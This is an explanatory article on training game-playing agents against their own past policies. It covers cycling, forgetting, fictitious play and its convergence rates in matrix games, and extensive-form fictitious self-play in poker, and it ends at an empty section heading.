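# Training agents against their own past policies: fictitious self-play, heuristic sampling and ranked policy memory

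## Why agents are trained against their own past policies

In self-play, a computer program learns a game by practising against itself. Researchers have used it to build programs for chess, Go, poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2 that play at or above the level of top human players. It suits any game that a computer can simulate, because the computer can generate unlimited practice games. In the simplest form, every player in a practice game uses the newest version of the program. This works well in some games and badly in others. A program that meets only its newest version can learn to beat that version while losing its ability to beat older ones, and it can end up cycling through the same strategies. The usual remedy is to save old versions during training and use them later as opponents, or as partners in cooperative games.

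### Policies, returns and equilibria

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation an agent can observe. A policy for rock-paper-scissors is just three probabilities, one per hand sign, while a policy for a video game is usually a large neural network. The agent receives rewards as it plays (often just +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end), and the *return* is their total over a game. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, making actions that led to higher returns more probable.

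A policy's payoff depends on what the other players do. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) defines a *zero-sum* game as one in which the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players, one side's gain is the other's loss. Every other game is *general-sum*, including games in which everyone may gain or lose together and, at the extreme, games in which all players receive the same reward.

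A *best response* is a policy that gets the highest possible average score against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. It is also the best response to someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, though it then scores only a quarter of a point per game on average. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, this means both players choose each sign a third of the time.

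*Exploitability* measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Write $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the average return of player 1, which is also the average loss of player 2. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the formula:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

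The maximum is what player 1 could earn with a best response to $\pi_2$. The minimum is what player 1 earns when player 2 plays a best response to $\pi_1$. Half the difference is the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each side half the time. If both players always choose rock, the maximum is +1 and the minimum is −1, so exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game. If both play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, no strategy can earn more than zero on average against either of them, so exploitability is zero, as it is at every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

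### Cycling and forgetting

Suppose an agent starts out always playing rock, and each round of training replaces its policy with a best response to the last one. It switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new policy wins every game against its predecessor, so the results of those games alone would look like steady progress, but exploitability stays at 1. Switching from paper to scissors turns a draw with paper into a win and a loss to scissors into a draw, but it also turns a win over rock into a loss, which cancels both gains. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the company's StarCraft II program, uses the same game to explain how an agent can end up "chasing its tail".

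Allowing random play does not by itself fix this. Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly, so they can represent the even mixture, but Rudolph and colleagues note that they still tend to cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in plain self-play.

Self-play can fail to make progress in a *non-transitive* game such as rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) define transitive and cyclic games using $\phi(v, w)$, the score of agent $v$ against agent $w$. A game is transitive if each agent has a rating $f$ and the score is the difference in ratings, $\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$. In such a game, an agent that beats its predecessor must have a higher rating, so it also beats everyone the predecessor beat, and self-play steadily produces stronger agents. A game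 is cyclic if every agent's scores average out to zero over all possible opponents, so wins against some opponents are always offset by losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game in the class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Whether self-play makes progress therefore depends on how much of each a game contains.

Games that people actually play seem to have plenty of both skill differences and cycling. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture such a game as a top standing on its point, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling among policies of similar skill. They proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. In the proof, two policies use their early moves to encode their identities in stones on half the board. Either side can still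 win at that point, so they can then play out whatever result the cycle requires. Nobody would play Go this way, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect less cycling among strong players. But a learning program starts from random play, so it has to get through the skill levels with the most cycling before it becomes strong.

Their model also offers a reason to keep old policies. It sorts policies into layers, so that every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one and cycles occur only within a layer. If the stored opponents include a whole layer, any policy that beats them all must come from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that this kind of training converges even with a fixed amount of storage, provided that each new policy beats every stored one and that the store is at least as large as the lowest layer it starts from. Both conditions are hard to meet, because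 layers in a real game may be far too large to store, and reinforcement learning may fail to find a policy that beats every stored one even where one exists. The theorem explains why a varied set of opponents should help, but it doesn't guarantee that any practical number will be enough.

An agent can also get worse against old opponents without completing a cycle, which is called *forgetting*. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's paper on its Dota-playing system, uses the term "strategy collapse" for a severe form in which the agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to defeat its immediate predecessor and can no longer handle anything else.

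Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues measured forgetting in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the technical paper on AlphaStar. They took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions and averaged it over training. The figure was 46% under *current-policy self-play*, in which every player uses the newest policy, and about 70% under schemes that included past policies. The gap is wide, though these were small-scale runs on one map with one match-up. The agent trained by current-policy self-play still had a high Elo rating, a measure of strength computed from game results, against a separate set of test agents.

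A more recent experiment with simulated drones shows the same split. In *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one quadrotor tries to keep another in its field of view, and both learn by current-policy self-play. After 10,000 updates, the pursuer kept the evader from the same point in training in view 72.8% of the time in one run and 71.2% in another. By the end of training, at about 30,000 updates, it kept that saved evader in view only 53.6% and 42.7% of the time, but its score against the newest evader had risen to 90.9% and 79.3%. Part of that rise may come from weaker evaders, since they had also got worse at escaping a fixed scripted pursuer. Yet with the same amount of practice per role, current-policy self-play had the best average against the learned opponents for both pursuers and evaders, ahead of two methods that sampled past policies. Two runs per method are thin evidence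 for a ranking, but they do show that an agent can forget a particular opponent and still be the strongest on average.

Training against past policies can also be inefficient. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that sampling all past policies equally often wastes many games on much weaker opponents, from which the agent learns little. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, training against opponents from earlier in the same run gave slightly worse results than training against the current policy when the training budget was limited. The paper hypothesises that the learner used part of its budget on mistakes it could already punish, and that longer training might favour the more varied opponents.

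### What to store, whom to play and what to keep

A *checkpoint* is a frozen copy of a policy saved during training, and the *pool* is the set of checkpoints from which training draws opponents or partners. Methods differ in which policies enter the pool and in the *sampling rule*, which sets the probability of choosing each member for a game. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) bases its formal framework on these two decisions. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes much the same division as two nested loops. The inner loop improves one policy by reinforcement learning, and the outer loop assembles and weights the pool that policy trains against. In current-policy self-play, the pool has a single member, so the outer loop is unnecessary.

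Developers must also choose whether to deliver the last policy when training stops or the *average policy*, which is equivalent to drawing one past policy at random before each game and playing it to the end. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle above, the last policy always has exploitability 1, but the average of rock, paper and scissors has exploitability zero. That result depends largely on the game's symmetry, and averaging the policies from an arbitrary training run does not guarantee low exploitability. Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, provides this guarantee for two-player zero-sum games by also training each new policy against the average of the earlier ones. The guarantee covers only the average, so the last policy may still be easy to exploit.

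The final product of training can also be the whole pool. Balduzzi and colleagues aim for a population that covers the different ways of playing a game, because a non-transitive game may have no single best agent. Straka and colleagues instead produce a running average of the neural network's parameters. This differs from the average policy, which draws among old policies, because averaging the parameters creates a single new policy.

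### Three aims

In self-play research, "robust" and "strong" can refer to at least three different aims, which papers often don't distinguish. A pool of opponents that suits one aim can be a poor choice for another.

One aim of this training is to approximate an equilibrium. The case for it is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where, as *Student of Games* (2021) explains, an equilibrium policy does not lose on average to any opponent, even one that knows the policy and plays a best response to it. If the game favours one side, this assumes that the players alternate sides. Equilibria of these games are also interchangeable. If two laboratories find different ones, player 1's policy from one and player 2's from the other still form an equilibrium, so it does not matter which equilibrium training reaches.

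This protection can disappear when there is a third player. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give an example in which one player can relax or defend, while two others can each attack that player or attack each other. If the two attack each other, their attacks cancel, and the first player can safely relax. This is an equilibrium, because an attacker who alone switched to the relaxed player would gain from that player exactly what it lost to the other attacker. But if both attackers switch at once, the relaxed player loses twice the stake, even though it kept to its equilibrium policy. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) adds that games with more than two players may have several equilibria with different values, so it is unclear which one an agent should aim for. Self-play can still work in such games. MacQueen and Wright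 point to the programs that beat professionals at multiplayer poker without such a guarantee.

A different aim is to do well against the opponents an agent is likely to meet. Equilibrium play is safe, but it isn't designed to exploit their mistakes. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent to read the record of earlier hands against the same opponent and adapt to it. Its training opponents included highly rated past checkpoints, a separate store of other past checkpoints, and hand-written weak players. The flaws in the old policies were useful because they gave the agent mistakes to learn to exploit. In Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game used as a research test, the agent won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand from weak opponents, compared with about 0.5 for an agent trained only against the highly rated checkpoints.

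Strength against likely opponents is weak evidence of how hard an agent is to exploit. Vinyals and colleagues, whose StarCraft agent outranked 99.8% of ranked human players, state that their online matches did not directly measure how far someone could exploit it under repeated play. The clearest warning comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically against KataGo, a Go program of superhuman strength. The opponent was not good at Go in general, but it won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training data, which made the attack harder. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still won 56% of its games against an updated version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before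 each move.

The remaining aim is to cope with unfamiliar partners, whose mistakes can hurt the agent, unlike an opponent's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two tiny games. In the competitive game, an agent that prepares for the best possible opponent picks a move worth at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner picks the move that could bring both of them 8 points, but they get 1, the worst result available, when the human errs. In experiments with a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a model of human play. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

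Partners can fail together even when neither makes a mistake. MacQueen and Wright describe a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b* and score a point only if they match. One training run may settle on *a* and another on *b*. Each agent then always scores with copies of itself, but the two never score with each other. Training against past policies may not solve this, because a run that settled on *a* may have saved only unskilled early policies and skilled ones that play *a*, with none that consistently plays *b*.

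## Fictitious play in small matrix games

Fictitious play is the oldest method of training against past policies, and it is easiest to follow in a *matrix game*, where two players each choose one action at the same time and a table gives the payoff for every pair of choices. Rock-paper-scissors is a matrix game with three rows and three columns. Players can calculate a best response from the table with simple arithmetic, so there is no neural network to train, and any cycling or progress comes only from the choice of opponents.

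### Brown's procedure

George Brown described fictitious play in an unpublished RAND Corporation report in 1949 and published it in 1951. Two players play the same game repeatedly. In each round, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far and plays a best response to those frequencies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) interprets this as each player assuming that the other uses one fixed random strategy throughout, and estimating that strategy from past play. The assumption is usually false, since both players keep changing what they do, but the procedure still works surprisingly well.

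For a zero-sum game, let $A_{ij}$ be the amount player 2 pays player 1 when player 1 chooses action $i$ and player 2 chooses action $j$. Write $\bar x_t$ and $\bar y_t$ for the frequencies with which players 1 and 2 have chosen their actions in the first $t$ rounds. In the next round they choose

$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i \,(A\bar y_t)_i, \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j \,(\bar x_t^{\top} A)_j$$

and the frequencies then move slightly towards the new choices:

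$$\bar x_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,\bar x_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,e_{i_{t+1}}, \qquad \bar y_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,\bar y_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,e_{j_{t+1}}$$

Here $e_i$ is the policy that always chooses action $i$. If several actions are equally good, a tie-breaking rule picks one, and the choice of rule considerably affects how fast the method converges.

Brown's rule is the same thing as training against a uniformly sampled past policy. To see why, write out what action $i$ earns on average against the frequencies:

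$$(A\bar y_t)_i = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} A_{i\,j_s}$$

The right-hand side is the average payoff of action $i$ against all of player 2's past actions. Action $i$ has the same expected payoff against an opponent who picks a past round at random and repeats player 2's action from that round. In a matrix game, always choosing one particular action is a complete policy, so the past actions are a pool of checkpoints, the sampling rule is uniform, and the action frequencies are the average policy. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) extends this correspondence to games with many moves.

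Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players take turns, so the second player knew the first player's newest choice, whereas almost all later work has both players update at once. The difference can matter, for example, when two players score only if they choose the same action and they start with different ones. If both update at once, each switches to the other's action and they fail to match again, but if they take turns, the second player matches the first.

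### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

In this example, both players update at once, start with rock, and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Since the game is symmetric and both follow the same rules, they always choose the same sign, and one set of counts is enough for both. The third column of the table shows the total payoff each sign would have earned against all the choices so far.

| After round | Rock, paper, scissors played | Totals for rock, paper, scissors | Next choice |
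|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | paper |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | paper |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | paper (tie) |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | scissors |
| 5 | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | scissors |
| 6 | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | scissors |
| 7 | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | scissors |
| 8 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | scissors |
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | rock (tie) |

After the opening rock, paper has the highest total, so both players switch to it. Paper draws with paper, so its total stays at 1 while the total for scissors rises by one each round. Scissors takes the lead after round 4. Rock then needs five rounds of scissors to climb from −3 to 2. The next runs are seven rounds of rock, nine of paper and eleven of scissors. Each run is two rounds longer than the last because the next sign to be played starts further behind.

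After 9 rounds, the average policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. An opponent who always plays rock beats scissors 5/9 of the time and loses to paper 3/9 of the time, for an average gain of 2/9. No other reply does better, and both players have the same average policy, so exploitability is 2/9. After 36 rounds, each player has played rock 8 times, paper 12 times and scissors 16 times, and always playing rock against that average earns (16 − 12)/36 = 1/9.

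The pattern continues. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact counts after $t = 9k^2$ rounds: $3k^2 - 2k$ rocks, $3k^2$ papers and $3k^2 + 2k$ scissors. The best reply then earns a total of $2k$, so

$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{2k}{9k^2} = \frac{2}{9k} = \frac{2}{3\sqrt{t}}$$

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves exploitability. After 900 rounds, the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and exploitability is 1/45. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 4,400 rounds.

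The latest pair of actions, however, is as exploitable in round 900 as it was in round 1, with an exploitability of 1. In round 900 both players choose scissors, and an opponent who knew this would win every game with rock. The average policy therefore converges to the equilibrium, but the latest policy cycles forever.

### Where the average converges

Brown conjectured that the same thing happens in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, and Robinson (1951) proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. As the number of rounds grows, the exploitability of the two average policies goes to zero, whatever the tie-breaking rule. The proof covers both simultaneous and alternating updates. In Robinson's numerical examples, the alternating version seemed to converge faster.

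The proof is by induction on the size of the payoff matrix. It keeps running totals for both players' actions, as in the table above, and tracks the gap between player 1's highest total and player 2's lowest (player 2 wants to minimize player 1's payoff). Exploitability is half this gap divided by $t$, so the theorem holds if the gap grows more slowly than $t$. The proof then divides the rounds into long stretches of equal length.

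- In some stretches, at least one action is never a best response. The players then behave as they would in a smaller game without that action, where the gap grows slowly by the induction hypothesis.
- In the other stretches, every action is a best response at some moment. No total can then be far from the lead. At the end of such a stretch the gap is at most four times the length of the stretch times the largest payoff, however many rounds came before it.

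Long runs of the first kind add little to the gap, and a run of the second kind gives a new upper bound on it. In both cases, the gap grows more slowly than $t$.

Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play does not always converge to equilibrium. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, lists the main classes in which researchers have proved that it does. These include games with two actions per player, games in which one player has two actions and the other has any number (as long as certain payoffs do not coincide), games in which all players have identical interests, and *potential games*, in which a single function of the players' choices rises whenever one player gains by switching. Even with two actions each, an unlucky tie-breaking rule can prevent convergence in some games. Berger gives a short proof of convergence for a broad class of potential games without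 such payoff coincidences. It uses Brown's alternating version of fictitious play, in which every switch is an improvement for the player who makes it. In a potential game, a series of such improvements cannot lead back to where it started.

The standard counterexample is a game in Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). Each player has three actions, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose each action with equal probability. In rock-paper-scissors terms, one player (the copier) scores a point for matching the other's sign, and the other (the leader) scores a point for choosing the sign that beats the copier's. Otherwise nobody scores. The players compete, but they also have a reason to coordinate, because both want to avoid the pairs of signs that score nothing for either.

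In Shapley's game, if both players start fictitious play on rock, the leader moves to paper and the copier eventually follows. The leader then moves to scissors, the copier follows again, and the cycle repeats. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, cycles in a similar way, but its latest run is a shrinking part of the history: 5 rounds out of 9, then 11 out of 36, and 59 out of 900. In Shapley's game, each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up about a third of all rounds played. This keeps shifting the averages, which circle the equilibrium at a distance and never reach it. In *Fictitious Play in 3 × 3 Games*, Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007) added an adjustable parameter to the game and found that this regular cycle can break down into chaotic behaviour.

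Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* shows by example that fictitious play can fail to converge even when the players gain by coordinating. In these games, players who eventually forget old actions and occasionally act at random do coordinate in the long run with probability one. This is an early hint that keeping every past policy, which Robinson's theorem relies on in zero-sum games, may be the wrong choice when the aim is to coordinate with a partner.

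### How slow convergence can be

In 1958, Harold Shapiro used Robinson's proof to bound how slowly fictitious play can converge. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, exploitability falls at least as fast as a constant times $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. This bound is very weak. With ten actions each, the exponent is 1/18, so halving the bound takes $2^{18}$, or about 260,000, times as many rounds. For rock-paper-scissors, the bound gives an exponent of 1/4, while the calculation above gives 1/2.

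Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that exploitability falls at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum matrix game, whatever its size. Numerical experiments seemed to support this. In 2014, *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, by Daskalakis and Pan, refuted the version of the conjecture that allows arbitrary tie-breaking. In their game, each player picks one of $n$ numbers, and player 1 wins one point from player 2 if the numbers match. If an adversary breaks every tie and can break it differently each time, exploitability can fall as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$.

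The result relied on adversarial tie-breaking, which nobody uses in practice, so it did not rule out a weaker form of the conjecture. In 2021 Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed that a fixed order of preference among tied actions restores the $t^{-1/2}$ rate in the same game. It was still unknown whether fictitious play could converge more slowly than $t^{-1/2}$ without adversarial tie-breaking.

Wang settled it in 2025 with a game with ten actions per player, where exploitability falls only as $t^{-1/3}$. No ties occur after the first round, so no tie-breaking rule helps. Because the game is symmetric, exploitability equals the highest running total divided by $t$, as in the hand calculation. Convergence is therefore slow only if the highest total keeps growing quickly. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors its growth slows, because each lap round the three signs takes longer than the last and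 adds only 2 to the highest total.

Wang's game avoids this slowdown by combining three copies of rock-paper-scissors, which account for nine of the ten actions. The players use the tenth only in the first round, to set the starting totals. While the players cycle within the first copy, the payoffs between copies steadily raise the totals of the second copy and lower those of the third. Eventually an action in the second copy has the highest total and play moves there, then later to the third copy and back to the first. Play in each copy undoes the progress made in the others, so when the players return to a copy, the highest total climbs about as fast as if that copy's game had only just begun.

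Up to constant factors, the $k$-th stay in a copy lasts $k^2$ rounds and adds $k$ to the highest total. After $k$ stays, the players have played $t \approx k^3$ rounds and the highest total is about $k^2$. Exploitability is therefore about $k^2/k^3 = 1/k$, or $t^{-1/3}$. Each move happens on time only if the payoffs between copies have the right values, which Wang found by brute-force computer search.

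Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that convergence can be even slower than $t^{-1/3}$. For every integer $k \ge 2$, they constructed a game in which exploitability falls as $t^{-1/k}$, again with no ties after the first round. The game has $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player, so 20 actions are enough for $t^{-1/4}$ and 76 for $t^{-1/8}$. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

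The method starts from rock-paper-scissors and turns each slow game into a slower one. Each step keeps the existing payoffs and adds one "endpoint" action and two groups of "reset" actions. Play follows the old game for a long stretch, until the endpoint action becomes the best response. The reset actions then bring the old game's totals to a higher level, in the same relative positions they need for another long stretch. Repeating the construction lowers the exponent from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so no single exponent, however small, holds for all zero-sum games.

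Two questions remain open. The first is how slowly fictitious play can converge in games with $n$ actions. The exponent in the new games shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the one in Robinson's bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the worst-case exponent could lie anywhere between them. The second is which games converge at Karlin's rate. Proofs so far cover generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors and games like the number-matching one, under conditions on the tie-breaking rule and, for rock-paper-scissors, the starting point.

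### Two faster variants

Much of the slowness comes from overshooting. In rock-paper-scissors, the players keep playing scissors long after the average has enough of it, because rock still has a lower payoff against that average. In continuous time, where the average moves in infinitely small steps, exploitability falls as $1/t$, but discrete rounds slow this down. Recent variants try to recover the faster rate.

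Cloud and colleagues have each player look one step ahead. In anticipatory fictitious play, a player first works out how the opponent would respond to the current averages, adds that response to the opponent's record as if it had already happened, and then plays a best response to the result. In symbols, player 1 computes

$$y'_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j\,(\bar x_t^{\top} A)_j, \qquad \bar y'_{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,\bar y_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,y'_{t+1}$$

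and responds to $\bar y'_{t+1}$ in place of $\bar y_t$. (Here $y'_{t+1}$ stands for the policy that always plays the anticipated action.) Only the actions actually played go into the permanent record.

With the same opening and tie-breaking order as before, the players now choose rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, and the average is even after six rounds. The average does not stay even, but Cloud and colleagues prove that the highest total in rock-paper-scissors never exceeds 2. Exploitability is therefore at most $2/t$. In general, no method based on plain averaging can beat the $1/t$ rate, because the average moves only about $1/t$ per round.

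Each round of the anticipatory version requires computing two best responses, so a fair comparison counts best responses rather than rounds. Cloud and colleagues made this comparison on 1,000 random games with 30 actions per player. Ordinary fictitious play did better in many of the games at first, but after about 130 best responses the anticipatory version was ahead in practically all of them. The only worst-case bound they prove for all zero-sum games is the same as the one for ordinary fictitious play, so the evidence for a general advantage is experimental.

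Anticipatory fictitious play can be applied to stored policies with a small change to the sampling rule. Ordinary fictitious play trains each new policy against all earlier ones with equal probability, while the anticipatory version uses every second earlier policy plus the most recent one. Cloud and colleagues tested both with reinforcement learning, in ten runs each with eleven policies per run. In a simple fighting game with up to 20 points available, the anticipatory version cut estimated exploitability from 10.6 to 7.4. In a grid-world version of rock-paper-scissors it made no difference. Their estimate uses the next policy in the pool as the exploiter, so it could be too low if that policy was poorly trained.

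Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, change the step size. Brown's procedure always gives the new best response weight $1/(t+1)$ in the average. Their "almost greedy" version tries different weights and picks the one that gives the lowest exploitability. Starting from rock, it first puts a weight of 2/3 on paper, so the average becomes one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Paper and scissors are now equally good replies. If the tie goes to paper, any further step towards paper raises exploitability, so the best weight is zero and the procedure is stuck. To prevent this, Markakis and Santorinaios require a tiny minimum step, which is why the method is only "almost" greedy. As a result, exploitability eventually levels off at a small value unless the minimum step also shrinks.

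They prove a convergence rate of $1/t$ times a constant that depends on the game, which they could not bound. On a random game with 50 actions per player, their method reached an accuracy of $10^{-4}$ in about 4 seconds, while ordinary fictitious play took about 195. In every round, the step-size search computes exploitability at many trial weights. This takes little computation with a payoff table, but it would take far more in a large game, where measuring exploitability even once can mean training a new opponent.

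### What the rates mean in practice

Fictitious play still converges in all of the slow examples, so they are consistent with Robinson's theorem. But they rule out any general guarantee that exploitability will be below 0.01 after a given number of rounds, unless that number is astronomically large or depends on the game.

They are also a poor guide to typical games. Markakis and Santorinaios report that ordinary fictitious play has been observed to converge at about $t^{-1/2}$, although this is unproved for random games. The slowest examples depend on finely tuned payoffs, and their rates apply only after an enormous number of rounds. In the 20-action game of Abernethy and colleagues, the first full phase of the slow pattern takes about $10^{67}$ rounds. By the time the $t^{-1/4}$ rate applies, exploitability is less than $10^{-56}$ of the largest payoff in the table, which is far too small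 to matter. Their parameters are deliberately conservative, so less extreme examples may exist. In Wang's ten-action game, the slow pattern appears early, but its effect is still modest. Wang's formulas give an exploitability of about 0.0065 after 63,500 rounds, compared with 0.0026 for rock-paper-scissors.

In large games, the more pressing problem is that only a few rounds are practical. A round of fictitious play takes a computer almost no time in rock-paper-scissors, but in a video game it requires training a new policy. The experiments of Cloud and colleagues took about five days per run to produce eleven policies. After eleven rounds, fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors still has an exploitability of 2/11, or about 0.18. With so few rounds, a method's behavior in its first few steps matters more than its long-run convergence exponent. This is one reason some later methods, such as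 double oracle, compute an equilibrium among the stored policies instead of weighting them equally.

A developer also can't wait for the average policy to stop changing, because in some games it never does. In a small example from Moon, player 1 chooses top or bottom. Player 2 can bet against top (and pay 1 if player 1 chose top), bet against bottom (and pay 1 if player 1 chose bottom), or pay a flat fee of 1/4. In equilibrium, player 2 always pays the fee, and player 1 may choose top with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4.

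Under fictitious play, player 1's frequency of top drifts back and forth across this range forever. While the frequency is inside the range, player 2 pays the fee, which is the same for top and bottom, so player 1 has no reason to switch and repeats one action until the frequency leaves the range. Player 2 then starts betting that player 1 will keep repeating that action. This makes the other action profitable, and player 1 eventually switches to it. Moon proved in April 2026 that no tie-breaking rule can stop this drift, in this game or in a class of similar games, if player 1 starts without any history.

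The wandering is harmless in itself, since every point in the range is an equilibrium policy and exploitability still goes to zero. An average policy that keeps changing therefore does not show that training has failed to converge. Exploitability is the reliable check. It takes a few lines of arithmetic when the payoff table is known, but a player who sees only how well each action has done so far cannot compute it.

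## Fictitious self-play in poker

Brown's procedure needs a payoff table, and even a small poker game is too large for one. Each row of the table would have to be a complete plan, with an action for every situation that could come up. A player with 20 possible decisions and three actions at each has $3^{20}$ plans, or about 3.5 billion. Yet 60 probabilities, one per action at each decision, are enough to write down any policy for that player. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, worked out how to run fictitious play on those probabilities directly. ("Extensive form" is the game theorists' term for a game written as a tree of successive moves.)

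A poker player can base a decision only on their own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. Game theorists call these together an *information state*. Hands that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards belong to the same information state, so a policy has to treat them alike.

### Averaging policies that reach different decisions

The first obstacle is computing the average policy. In a matrix game, this means counting how often each action came up. But in a game with several moves, averaging the action probabilities at each decision separately gives the wrong policy.

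Suppose two past policies count equally in the average. The first policy's earlier actions bring it to a certain decision late in the hand with probability 0.9, and the second's with probability only 0.1. At that decision, the first policy always raises and the second never does. Over 1,000 hands, 500 with each policy, the decision comes up 450 times under the first and 50 times under the second. The player raises in 450 of those 500 cases, so the average policy raises with probability 0.9, not the 0.5 that a simple average would give.

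In general, let $x_{\pi}(s)$ be the product of the probabilities that policy $\pi$ gives to the player's own earlier actions on the way to information state $s$. If two policies have weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, their average chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\sigma(a \mid s) = \frac{\lambda_1 x_{\pi_1}(s)\,\pi_1(a \mid s) + \lambda_2 x_{\pi_2}(s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\lambda_1 x_{\pi_1}(s) + \lambda_2 x_{\pi_2}(s)}$$

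The cards and the opponent's actions also affect the probability that a hand reaches $s$, but they contribute the same factor under both policies, so they cancel out. If players never forget what they have seen and done, as the formula assumes, the new policy produces exactly the same distribution of hands as a random draw between the two old ones, whatever the opponent does.

### Full-width extensive-form fictitious play

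With the correct average, fictitious play needs only two operations per round. The program first computes each player's best response $\beta$ to the opponent's average policy, by working backwards through the whole game tree. It then mixes $\beta$ into the player's own average policy $\pi_t$ with step size $\alpha$, which is $1/(t+1)$ in Brown's version:

$$\pi_{t+1}(s) = \pi_t(s) + \frac{\alpha\,x_{\beta}(s)}{(1-\alpha)\,x_{\pi_t}(s) + \alpha\,x_{\beta}(s)}\,\bigl(\beta(s) - \pi_t(s)\bigr)$$

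The fraction can be very different from $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, the current average reaches a decision with probability 0.1, and the new best response always reaches it. The fraction is then 0.1/0.19, so the policy at that decision moves 53% of the way to the best response. The policy doesn't change at decisions that the best response never reaches.

Heinrich and colleagues call this full-width extensive-form fictitious play (XFP), where "full-width" means that every round visits every state of the game. XFP is exactly equivalent to fictitious play on the enormous payoff table, so Robinson's convergence theorem applies to it, but the computation per round grows only in proportion to the number of game states.

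Heinrich and colleagues also tested how much the weighting matters. They compared XFP with a 1996 version of fictitious play for game trees, which used the step $1/(t+1)$ at every decision, regardless of how often each policy reached it. They ran both versions five times for 400,000 iterations on Leduc Hold'em, which uses a six-card deck with three ranks in two suits. Each player gets one private card, and the dealer reveals one public card between the two betting rounds. The unweighted version behaved erratically, while every run of XFP came much closer to equilibrium.

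### Errors that fictitious play can tolerate

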